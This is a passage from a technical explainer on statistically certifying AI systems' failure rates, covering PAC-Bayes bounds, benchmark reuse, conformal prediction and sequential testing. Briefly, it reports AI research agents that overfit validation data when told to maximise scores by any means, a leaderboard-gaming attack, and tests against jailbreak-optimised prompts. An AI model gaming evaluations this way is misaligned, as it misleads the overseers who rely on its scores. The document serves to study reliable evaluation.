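Classical learning theory measures the capacity of a whole class of models instead of counting or describing the models. The *VC dimension*, for example, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and *Rademacher complexity* measures how well the class can fit random labels. A large network can fit random labels almost perfectly, so these measures cannot rule out that its success on the training data is pure memorisation. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that the resulting bounds are often *vacuous*, meaning that the upper limit they place on the error rate is 100% or more.

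A plain description-length bound does no better. A network with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits. To certify an error rate below 1% with this bound, the developer would need almost nine trillion examples on which the network makes no errors.

Compression helps because the developer has to describe only what the data changed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that if the pretrained model was fixed beforehand, the parameter update is enough to reconstruct the trained model. The developer can train a small update, round its numbers to a few bits each (*quantisation*) and compress the result. The guarantee then covers the rounded model, so the developer has to deploy that version.

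### Certified safety judges

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026), Lamb, Torr and Rudner use this approach to certify models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned five guardrail models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four labelled datasets, using the same examples for training and certification. Their most compact method, LoRA-GT, freezes the original weights and learns one to four numbers per layer. For Llama Guard 3 8B, storing one 2-bit number for each of the 32 layers takes 64 bits, plus 16 for a shared scale. Giving each layer its own scale would raise the total from 80 bits to 576.

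The table gives the range over the five models, with bounds at 95% confidence. LoRA is the standard method for small updates.

| Dataset | Examples | LoRA-GT: upper bound on error rate | LoRA-GT: error rate on test data | Ordinary LoRA: error rate on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36–40% | 14–20% | 9–11% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26–31% | 13–20% | 8–12% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 18–32% | 14–28% | 11–12% |
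| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 17–23% | 16–21% | 14–15% |

Ordinary LoRA was more accurate but had vacuous bounds in every case, because its updates took too many bits to describe (between 0.8 and 28 million on BeaverTails). For LoRA-GT, rounding to 2 bits gave better bounds than rounding to 4 bits on the two small datasets but worse bounds on the two large ones, where the loss of accuracy outweighed the saving in bits.

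The Egida bounds are loose because, with only 792 examples, even a very short description adds a lot to the bound. If a judge with a 100-bit update gets 15% of the examples wrong, the PAC-Bayes bound on its error rate is about 36%. If the examples had not been used in training, the exact bound would be about 17%.

A holdout is therefore hard to beat when labels are plentiful. An ordinary LoRA judge that made 140 errors on 1,000 held-out BeaverTails examples would get an upper bound of about 16%, lower than any of the compressed judges got. Those examples would be only 0.3% of the data. In Lamb and colleagues' comparison, holdout bounds became tighter once about 10% of the examples were held out on the two small datasets, and about 1% on Aegis. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) also describes the best bounds for neural networks as much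 weaker than estimates from a held-out test. PAC-Bayes is most useful when labels are too scarce to spare any from training.

The certificates hold only while the generator (the model being judged) keeps the same weights, decoding settings and system prompt, and users keep sending prompts from the same distribution. The certification examples must also be absent from the guardrail's original training data, because otherwise the prior would depend on them. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no such overlap. The certified error rate combines missed failures with false alarms, so the certificate cannot replace a separate bound on sensitivity.

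Li and Long apply PAC-Bayes to the choice of a recipe for answering, and their bound stays valid however often the developer checks the results before stopping. For gpt-4.1-mini on 659 school mathematics problems, the selected recipe took a majority vote over five answers. Its error rate was 3.9% both on those problems and on 660 held-out ones, and its certified upper bound was 10.9%. Much of the gap between the error rate and the bound comes from allowing the developer to stop at any time. With three recipes and no errors on 1,024 problems, their bound is 2.1%, while a union bound for a test of fixed length is 0.4%.

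### Repeated use of one public test set

All these corrections require the list of candidates, or the prior, to be independent of the test data. On a public benchmark, developers see the scores of earlier models and design new ones in response. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, note that Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies directly, even if the questions stay hidden.

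A bound is still possible if the developer learns about the test set only through its scores. A score on 1,000 pass/fail questions has 1,001 possible values, so 100 scores allow 1,001¹⁰⁰ sequences, each leading to one final model. A union bound over all of them gives an upper limit of 50% on the failure rate of a final model that failed none of the questions.

Less informative feedback makes the bound much tighter. Bertran and colleagues used a *ladder*, which reveals only whether a new model beats the best so far. With 5,000 test examples and 50 submissions, about 14 million possible histories lead to the seventh improvement. The margin for that model is 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the first submission. In their experiments, AI research agents did at least as well with this feedback as with full scores.

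Ordinary reuse of the same data seems to do less damage than the worst case suggests. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of over 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) gives one reason: models trained for the same benchmark make similar predictions, which leaves less noise to exploit. Bertran and colleagues propose another, that successful strategies are simple. In their experiments, a fresh agent given only the training data and a 32-token summary of an earlier agent's strategy could largely match the earlier agent's performance. When Bertran and colleagues instead gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Fresh agents could not reproduce those gains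 from short summaries.

This evidence is reassuring about ordinary research, but a developer seeking a certificate has a strong incentive to score well. Allouah and Duchi tested a deliberate attack in which they submitted thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two language models, then used the feedback to combine the rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the final rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials, averaged over four benchmarks. The figure was 95% when the leaderboard revealed the task-by-task results of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks.

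The theory is consistent with this. With a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for k submissions grows with log k. If the number of criteria also grows in proportion to log k, the test size needed grows with √k, so 100 times as many submissions need a test ten times as long. Safety benchmarks that publish a separate score for each hazard are closer to the second case.

Contamination is a separate problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found base models that could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Counting submissions does not help with contamination, because the model learned about the test from its training data, not from scores. A certifier can avoid both problems by drawing a private sample from the named population after the developer has frozen the model.

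### Why a retrained model needs a new certificate

A holdout certifies one fitted model, but developers often want to make the broader claim that their training procedure produces safe models. Luo and Barber (2024) prove in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that this claim needs far more data. They consider *black-box tests*, which can run the training procedure any number of times on any data, including simulated data, but cannot analyse its code.

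Let n be the size of the training set, N the total number of examples available, τ the threshold and α the permitted probability of a false certificate. If the worst possible model fails every time and N is large, even a procedure that always produces perfect models passes with probability at most about

α × (1/(1 − τ))^(N/n).

For τ = 1% and α = 5%, a tester with ten times as much data as one training run uses can pass the perfect procedure at most 5.5% of the time. A tester that ignored the data and passed procedures at random would pass it 5% of the time.

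Rare training examples can have large effects, which makes a procedure's average failure rate hard to test. Suppose a procedure produces a perfect model unless its training data include a certain kind of corrupted example, in which case the model always fails. If 1% of training sets contain such an example, the procedure's average failure rate is 1%, which is at the threshold. A dataset ten times the size of a training set contains no such example about 90% of the time, and the tester then cannot tell this procedure from a perfect one, even by retraining on subsets of the data.

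The best test is close to the obvious one, in which the tester splits the data into separate batches, trains a model on each and tries each model on one new example. Certifying a failure rate below 1% takes 299 batches without a failure, or about 30 million examples if each training run uses 100,000. Certifying one fitted model takes only 299 held-out examples.

The limit can still apply when training is *stable*, meaning that removing one example changes the model's losses little on average. Luo and Barber show that it applies unless training is so stable that different training sets give models with nearly the same failure rate. In that case, testing one of those models is enough, but the developer has to justify the stability assumption on other grounds.

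*Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) shows that if a class of models can fit far more than n² data points perfectly, a sample of n points almost never gives a useful lower limit on the best error rate in the class. A developer can certify that a model's failure rate is low, but cannot use the test data alone to show that no other model in the class would do better.

A certificate for the June weights therefore does not carry over to the July weights, even if the developer used the same code and similar data. The new model needs its own test, though not necessarily new prompts. Suppose a certifier keeps 1,000 prompts private, plans to test up to ten versions, tells the developer only whether each one passed, and retires the prompts after the first version that does not pass. While testing continues, the developer knows only that every earlier version passed, so the next model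 cannot depend on the prompts in any other way, and a union bound over ten versions is valid. Each version with no failures gets an upper bound of 0.53% on its failure rate, and all ten certificates hold together with 95% confidence.

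## Calibrating when a model may answer

A developer whose model fails too often can sometimes add a rule that restricts its output instead of retraining it. The rule might return a set of possible answers, delete doubtful statements or decline to answer. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, uses a calibration set to choose how strict the rule must be to keep the error rate at or below a chosen level α. The guarantee covers the model and the rule together, so it no longer holds if someone removes the rule.

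### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, *split conformal prediction*, needs a trained model and n labelled examples that the developer did not use in training. It has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a *score* that is high when an answer fits an input badly. For a classifier, a common score is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the answer.
2. The developer computes the score of the correct answer for each calibration example.
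3. The cut-off is the kth smallest of these n scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.
4. For each new input, the *prediction set* contains every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

Suppose a model routes customers' messages to one of four departments and the developer accepts an error rate of 20%. Nine calibration messages have the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. Since k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, the cut-off is the eighth-lowest score, 0.60, and a prediction set contains every department with a probability of at least 40%. If the model assigns a new message 48% for billing and 42% for refunds, the set contains both, and a person has to choose between them. If it assigns 93% for billing, the set contains only billing. If no department reaches 40%, the set is empty. The system can then pass the message to a person, but an empty set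 still counts as an error under the guarantee.

The proof of coverage needs only exchangeable data. If there are no ties, the score of the new input's correct answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 when ranked with the n calibration scores. The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when this rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). The developer chose k so that this probability is at least 1 − α. It is also less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the coverage is only slightly higher than required. Ties can only raise the coverage.

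The proof does not depend on the quality of the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. Bates and colleagues point out that the training data may come from a different distribution, as long as the calibration data and the new data come from the same one. Weighted and adaptive versions relax this condition for some kinds of distribution shift. But the developer must fix the model and the score before calibration, because choosing between models on the calibration set invalidates the guarantee.

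### What one calibration set delivers

The guarantee is an average over both calibration sets and new inputs. A developer usually calibrates only once, so users get the coverage of that one cut-off. For i.i.d. data without ties, this realised coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With 100 calibration examples and α = 10%, k is 91 and the distribution is Beta(91, 10), which has a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Realised coverage is below 90% for 45% of calibration sets and below 85% for 5.5% of them. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a developer draws an unfavourable calibration set.

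An unlucky cut-off affects every later use. Over 10,000 uses, the system in this example makes 990 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 300, compared with about 30 if the errors were independent. A larger calibration set reduces this risk. With 1,000 examples, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* describes as sufficient for most purposes, realised coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

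*Full conformal prediction* uses every example for both training and calibration, but the developer must retrain the model for each candidate answer. It has the same guarantee of average coverage across datasets, so coverage on a particular dataset can be much lower. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* constructs a score for which realised coverage is zero on nearly a fraction α of large datasets. With this score and α = 10%, about one developer in ten would get no coverage, while the others would get almost complete coverage.

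### A guarantee for the cut-off in use

A certificate needs a high probability that the cut-off in use is good enough. For i.i.d. data, the exact binomial bound provides this. The developer finds the largest number of failures, c, in n trials for which the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is below α, then sets the cut-off so that at most c calibration scores lie above it. With 100 examples and α = 10%, c is 4, so the cut-off moves from the 91st smallest score to the 96th.

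| Calibration examples | Guarantee of 90% coverage | Cut-off | Average coverage | Chance that realised coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | On average | 91st score | 90.1% | 45% |
| 100 | With 95% confidence | 96th score | 95.0% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | On average | 901st score | 90.0% | 48% |
| 1,000 | With 95% confidence | 916th score | 91.5% | 4.9% |

The higher cut-off makes the prediction sets larger, but this cost shrinks as the calibration set grows.

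The *risk-controlling prediction sets* of Bates and colleagues extend this approach to other losses. For each setting of the rule, the developer computes an upper confidence bound on the average loss, then chooses the most lenient setting for which this bound, and the bound at every stricter setting, is below α. The developer can try many settings on the same data without a correction because the true average loss never rises as the rule gets stricter. The chosen setting can have a true average loss above α only if the confidence bound fails at the point where the true loss crosses α. That point does not depend on the data, so the probability of this error is at most 5%.

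An operator who recalibrates every week with fresh data and cares about the total number of errors over several years may need only the average guarantee, but a certifier who approves a single release needs the high-probability version. This version requires i.i.d. data, because the empirical distribution of scores that are only exchangeable may not converge to their true distribution, however many scores the developer collects.

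### The smallest error rate that a calibration set supports

If α is below 1/(n + 1), then k is n + 1, but there are only n calibration scores. The developer has to set the cut-off to infinity, so every prediction set contains every possible answer. With 100 examples, this happens for any α below about 1%.

For an error rate of 0.3%, the average guarantee requires at least 333 examples. With exactly 333, the cut-off is the largest calibration score, and the realised error rate exceeds 0.3% for 37% of calibration sets. The high-probability guarantee requires at least 998 examples, the same number as a zero-failure test of the bare model at that error rate. For an error rate of one in a million, even the average guarantee requires 999,999 labelled examples.

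### Controlling an expected loss

Some errors are a matter of degree. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend split conformal prediction to any loss that has a known maximum B and never rises as the rule gets stricter. Let λ be the strictness of the rule and R̂(λ) the average loss on the n calibration examples. The developer chooses the smallest λ for which

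(n / (n + 1)) R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the average loss after adding one imaginary example with the worst possible loss, B. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. To see why, suppose λ were chosen using the new case's real loss instead of the imaginary one. This choice would treat all n + 1 cases alike, so by exchangeability the new case's expected loss would equal the expected average over all of them, which is at most α. Since the real loss is at most B, the actual choice of λ is at least as strict, so its expected loss is no higher. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the method is the same as split conformal prediction.

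Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the fraction of polyp pixels the model missed. They set α to 10%, calibrated on 1,000 images and measured the loss on the other 781, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. The mean loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits had a loss above 10%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the average loss. A certifier who needs assurance about one particular calibration should use a risk-controlling prediction set.

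The requirement that the loss never rises is restrictive for language models. If the loss is the share of false statements among those that remain after filtering, deleting a true statement increases it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this requirement, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to B, whatever the value of α. Their repair is to replace each example's loss with the highest loss it reaches at that setting or any stricter one. This keeps the finite-sample guarantee but can make the rule much stricter than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a similar adjustment to the average loss curve. The adjusted curve is lower, but the method compares it directly with α, without the finite-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, meaning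 roughly that one extra example has little effect on the chosen setting. A loss that never rises ensures stability, but other procedures can be stable too.

### Coverage for each input and for each group

Average coverage can hide groups for which a system nearly always fails. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

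Ideally, coverage would be at least 1 − α for every individual input. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, with proving that this is impossible in any useful form. If inputs are continuous and the guarantee must hold for every distribution, the prediction intervals have infinite expected length. A similar argument applies to a prompt so rare that the calibration set almost certainly does not contain it. The data then cannot rule out any answer to that prompt, since each answer is correct under some distribution. The method must therefore include each possible answer with probability about 1 − α. It could do equally well by ignoring the data and returning all possible answers with probability 1 − α and none otherwise.

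Barber and colleagues also show that a weaker aim usually requires very wide intervals. Suppose the developer wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, without naming the groups. Aiming for 99.5% coverage overall is a simple way to achieve this, because errors then affect at most 0.5% of the population, which is 5% of a group of the minimum size. The theorem shows that no method can do essentially better than this kind of solution.

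The developer can do much better by naming the groups in advance and calibrating each one separately, but this requires enough data from every group. At an error rate of 1%, the average guarantee requires at least 99 examples per group. A guarantee with 95% confidence requires 299 per group, or 597 if there are 20 groups and all 20 guarantees must hold together. At these minimum sizes, the cut-off is the largest score in each group, so most developers will want more data to keep the prediction sets small.

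The groups can also depend on the correct label. For example, a developer can calibrate a guardrail on harmful answers alone. If a cut-off chosen this way blocks all of 299 independently drawn harmful answers, then with 95% confidence it will block at least 99% of new ones from the same distribution. This guarantee on sensitivity holds however rare harmful answers are, but it does not limit how many harmless answers the guardrail blocks.

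### Filtering a language model's answers

An open-ended question has too many possible answers to list, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build a prediction set by sampling answers from the model. They calibrate when to stop sampling and which answers to reject so that the set contains at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability, but the user still has to work out which answer is acceptable.

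In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) return a single answer with its doubtful parts removed. They had GPT-4 split each of its answers into separate claims and count how many of five alternative answers repeated each claim. Their filter deletes claims that score below a cut-off and merges the rest. An answer counts as an error if any false claim remains, so for each calibration example they found the lowest cut-off such that no false claims remained at that cut-off or any higher one. The usual conformal rule then uses these values to set one cut-off for all new answers.

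They labelled the claims themselves, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets. The results below are approximate.

| Dataset | Answers with no false claims before filtering | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (biographies) | 25% | 80% | 50% |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 75% | 90% | 25% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 75% | 90% | 10% |

The share of claims the filter removes depends on both the model and the target. GPT-4 often invented biographical details, so the filter had to remove half its claims to reach the 80% target. In one case the original answer listed four people named John Estes, and the filtered version kept only a blues guitarist. A more accurate model would lose fewer claims at the same target.

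To check the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on a random half of 50 prompts and tested on the other half, repeating this 1,000 times. The share of correct answers averaged close to the target but had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each test used only 25 prompts. With 25 calibration prompts, any target above about 96% would have required the filter to delete everything.

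A later talk, Bay Area Science's *Statistical methods for assessing the factual accuracy of large language models*, points out that the reliability of this approach can vary with the topic and that an imperfect score makes the filter remove too much. In mathematical reasoning, deleting one step can also leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

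### Resampling unsafe text

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) replaces unsafe text instead of deleting it. A guardrail model checks the response after each claim. If the risk score is too high, the system returns to the end of the previous claim and generates a new continuation. For a fixed setting, the paper gives a finite-sample bound on the average risk, which is the lower of the bounds from the sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality and a related binomial inequality. To certify several settings at once, it uses the Bonferroni correction.

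C-SafeGen was tested with Llama 3.1 models on AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Each prompt included added text that an automated attack had optimised to break the model's safeguards. With a target of 10%, the risk stayed below the target in every certified setting tested. Because the system replaces text, the paper measures its overhead in time rather than as a share of output withheld. It took about 7 seconds per prompt, or under 5 seconds when it stored earlier computations. Generating ten responses and keeping the safest took over 40 seconds and gave a higher average risk.

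The proof of the main theorem bounds only the average risk over prompts, although the theorem reads as a bound on the risk of an individual response. An average risk of 10% is compatible with one prompt in ten always producing a harmful response.

A more serious problem is that "risk" here means the guardrail's estimate of the probability that a response is unsafe. If a system rejects everything its guardrail would flag, the only harmful responses left are those the guardrail misses, so the measured risk can be close to zero while the true failure rate is much higher. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality. To certify the true failure rate, a tester could have people label a random sample of the final responses and apply the exact binomial bound.

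### Guarantees obtained by abstaining

These guarantees are arguably too easy to obtain. A system that always declines to answer never gives a false answer, and a set of all possible answers always contains the right one. Even random scores give valid coverage, because calibration makes the sets large enough to compensate. Mohri and Hashimoto accept that their filter may leave outputs that are "uninformative or even empty".

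Prediction sets are large because the model or the score is poor, not because the method is overcautious, since coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1) when there are no ties. This defends the method, but it does not make the system useful. A certifier should therefore set a minimum for usefulness as well as a maximum for errors. One measure of usefulness is the share of requests that the system answers. Each request is either answered or not, so this share has an exact bound too. If a system with a fixed rule answers 830 of 1,000 independently drawn requests, its answer rate is at least about 81% with 95% confidence.

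When a system may abstain, its certificate should also specify which requests the error rate covers. A system that answers 20% of requests and gives a wrong answer to 1% of all requests meets a 1% limit on errors per request, but 5% of its answers are wrong. Someone who relies on the answers needs a certificate for answered requests only, which requires more data. If the system answers 200 of 1,000 test requests without error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 0.3% per request but 1.5% per answer. These figures assume that the developer fixed the rule for when to answer before the test. The error rate per answer can rise as the rule gets stricter, so a developer who chooses the cut-off on the same data needs a method such as Learn then Test.

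The same problem affects systems that act only when the prediction set contains a single answer. Suppose half of all inputs get a single answer, which is right 80% of the time, and the other half get a set of all possible answers. Coverage is 90% overall but only 80% on the inputs where the system acts. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would reveal this gap. To certify such a system, the tester should count only the cases in which it acts.

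## Testing in sequence and stopping early

### Why repeated looks break a fixed-sample test

Most of the bounds so far require the tester to choose the number of trials in advance. But testers often watch the results arrive and stop once the model looks good enough. Suppose a tester computes the exact 95% upper bound after every trial and certifies the model as soon as the bound falls below 1%. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time then has a 10.7% chance of passing within 773 trials, about twice the permitted 5%.

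The chance of a false positive keeps growing with the number of looks at the data. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives figures for a trial of two equally good treatments, with a significance test at the 5% level at each look.

| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If the number of looks is unbounded, the chance that the running average will cross a limit designed for a single look reaches 100%, because the average keeps fluctuating around its true value.

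Bayesian methods avoid the problem only to the extent that the prior is accurate. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) points out that if the posterior odds for a claim are K to 1, the claim is false with probability 1/(K + 1), whether or not the tester stopped early. But if a particular model fails 1% of the time, a tester who stops when a uniform-prior bound drops below 1% will falsely certify it almost exactly as often as one who stops when the exact bound does.

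The UK AI Security Institute's tool optstop uses Bayesian stopping to save computation. Its main rule ends a test once the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). With a width of five percentage points, optstop would have cut 57% to 97% of about 2,000 planned trials in each of nine settings, and the average score would have moved by 0.6 points. This is a good way to estimate a benchmark score, but a five-point interval is too wide to support a threshold of 0.3%. To avoid missing rare successes, optstop requires an interval five times narrower when the estimated success rate is below 1%, but none of the nine settings had a rate that low.

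### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* for quality control during the Second World War. The tester picks two failure rates and, after each trial, computes how much more probable the results so far are under one than under the other. For a threshold of 1%, the tester might compare a rate of 1%, which is unacceptable, with a rate of 0.1%. The test runs as follows:

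1. The evidence for 0.1% starts at zero.
2. Each pass adds ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905.
3. Each failure adds ln(0.001/0.01), or −2.303.
4. The tester certifies the model when the evidence reaches ln 20, or 2.996, and rejects it when the evidence falls to −2.996. Until then, testing continues.

A model with no failures passes after 332 trials. Each failure cancels the evidence from about 254 passes, so a model with one failure needs 587 trials in total. Two failures in the first 179 trials lead to rejection. The likelihood-ratio limit of 20 gives less than a 5% chance of certifying a model whose true failure rate is 1% or more, and less than a 5% chance of rejecting one whose true failure rate is 0.1%.

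The test is usually shorter than a comparable fixed one. A model that fails 0.1% of trials passes the test about 98% of the time, after about 420 trials on average. A fixed test with nearly the same power takes 628 trials and allows two failures. Models that fail 1% of trials are rejected even sooner, after about 250 trials on average.

Wald's test ends with probability one when trials are i.i.d., even if the true value lies between the two hypotheses. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* warns that the test may never end in that case, which is too pessimistic for i.i.d. trials. In this example, the test takes about 550 trials on average for a model with a failure rate of 0.39%, at which the evidence neither rises nor falls on average. A more practical weakness is that the evidence tends to fall for any rate above 0.39%, so the test rejects a model with a 0.5%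 failure rate about six times in ten, even though that model is safe enough for a 1% threshold.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

Wald's test is equivalent to a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each trial that the model will pass. A pass multiplies the gambler's money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the failure rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

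0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

The gambler's money is an example of an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value, if the hypothesis under test is true, is at most one whenever the tester stops. *Ville's inequality* states that if the hypothesis is true, an e-process E satisfies

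P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α dollars, or after T trials if that comes first. The gambler's expected wealth at that point is at most one dollar, so by Markov's inequality the probability of having at least 1/α dollars is at most α. This bound holds for every T, so it also holds with no time limit.

A tester who certifies a model when the money reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of false certification, however often the tester checks the results. The 5% covers every possible stopping point, so the reason for stopping doesn't matter. A tester whose testing budget runs out when the money is at $12 can resume next month from $12. The tester cannot discard a losing run and start again with a fresh dollar, because that would be a second test with its own 5% risk.

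The gambler can use earlier results to set the size of each bet, but must set it before seeing the next result. The gambler can also split the dollar between several strategies, because an average of e-processes is an e-process. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, notes that this makes a correction for multiple tests unnecessary. In the example, the gambler could bet 50 cents on a true failure rate of 0.1% and 50 cents on 0.5%. A model with no failures then needs at most 77 extra passes, and a model that fails 0.5% of the time has a much better chance of eventually being certified.

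### What the freedom to stop costs

The table compares Wald's test with the exact fixed tests for a 1% threshold at 95% confidence.

| Failures | Trials in a fixed test | Trials in Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,098 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 2,886 |

If a model has no failures, a test that can stop at any time needs 33 more trials than one with a fixed sample size. A gambler who stakes everything on each pass avoids the extra trials and reaches $20 after 299 clean ones, but a single failure then leaves the gambler with nothing. The gap between the two tests widens with more failures because the bet that needs 33 extra trials assumes a failure rate of 0.1%, and ten failures suggest a higher rate. A bet that adapts to the observed rate does better when there are more failures.

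A tester who expects few failures should usually choose the sequential test, because a fixed test requires committing to one row of the table in advance. The advantage of a fixed test is that the maximum number of trials is known.

### Confidence sequences and betting intervals

A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after each trial, and the probability that every interval contains the true value is at least 95%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value with this probability only at one sample size chosen beforehand.

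Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas build such sequences from bets in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. Their method also works for graded losses between 0 and 1. For an upper bound, the tester runs a separate game for every candidate value m of the average loss. After trials with losses X₁, …, Xₜ, the money in game m is

(1 + λ₁(m − X₁)) × … × (1 + λₜ(m − Xₜ)),

where the tester sets each stake λ, between 0 and 1/(1 − m), before seeing that trial's loss. If the true average is m, the game is fair. If it is lower, a good choice of stakes makes money. The tester rules out m once game m reaches $20. By Ville's inequality, the game for the true average ever reaches $20 with probability at most 5%, so the true value stays in every interval with probability at least 95%.

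The method also gives intervals for a fixed sample size. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, compare their widths with those of older methods. For large n, a two-sided 95% Hoeffding interval has a width of about 2.72/√n whatever the data. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein interval has a width of about 5.92σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation, and the betting interval has a width of at most about 5.43σ/√n. The betting interval does not require knowing σ. Shekhar and Ramdas also prove a lower limit on the width of any valid interval, and the betting interval matches this limit up to a factor of two and a logarithmic term.

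*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate language models, stopping when the interval is five percentage points wide. On every dataset tested, the interval at stopping missed the true value less than 5% of the time. The paper notes that this result covers only the stopping rule tested, and that the numerical grid used to compute the intervals has no formal guarantee.

### Asymptotic confidence sequences

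Finite-sample confidence sequences need strong assumptions, such as known limits on the losses. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, offer a middle course, which allows early stopping but gives up the finite-sample guarantee. They define an *asymptotic confidence sequence* as one whose width, divided by that of some true confidence sequence, tends to one as trials accumulate. Their version for an average X̄ₜ with sample standard deviation σ̂ₜ is

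X̄ₜ ± σ̂ₜ √[ (2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²)) × ln(√(tρ² + 1)/α) ],

where the tester chooses the constant ρ in advance to make the interval tightest around a planned sample size. The data must be i.i.d. with slightly more than a finite variance, but they need no known limits.

At the planned sample size, the 95% interval extends about 3.04σ̂/√t on each side of the estimate, compared with 1.96σ̂/√t for the ordinary CLT interval. The tester needs about 2.4 times as many trials to match the CLT interval's width. The table gives widths for 10,000 graded scores with a standard deviation of 0.05.

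| 95% interval | Approximate width | Allows early stopping | Finite-sample guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.027 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.003, plus 0.002 from a term that shrinks faster | No | Yes |
| Betting, fixed sample | 0.003, plus terms that shrink faster | No | Yes |
| CLT | 0.002 | No | No |
| Asymptotic confidence sequence | 0.003 | Yes | No |

Waudby-Smith and Arbour's team simulated repeated looks at an estimated treatment effect. The error rate of an ordinary 90% confidence interval started at 10% and quickly grew, while the error rate of an asymptotic confidence sequence never exceeded 10%.

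This method is useful for financial losses with no upper limit, for which no useful finite-sample interval exists. It is a poor choice for a pass/fail certificate because the interval's width is proportional to σ̂ₜ, so a test with no failures gives an interval of zero width, as with the standard interval. Wald's test avoids this problem and needs little more testing than a fixed test.

### Audits that choose their cases as they go

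Auditors often choose what to test next as well as when to stop. After seeing two wrong answers about chemistry, for example, an auditor will probably ask more chemistry questions. It is then hard to estimate the average failure rate from the results, because the auditor is looking for the worst cases. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what such an audit can establish, even with only 10 to 50 cases.

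They define a *failure mode* as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of the population, 5% in their experiments, and on which the model's accuracy is below a chosen bar. The audit then tests two opposed hypotheses:

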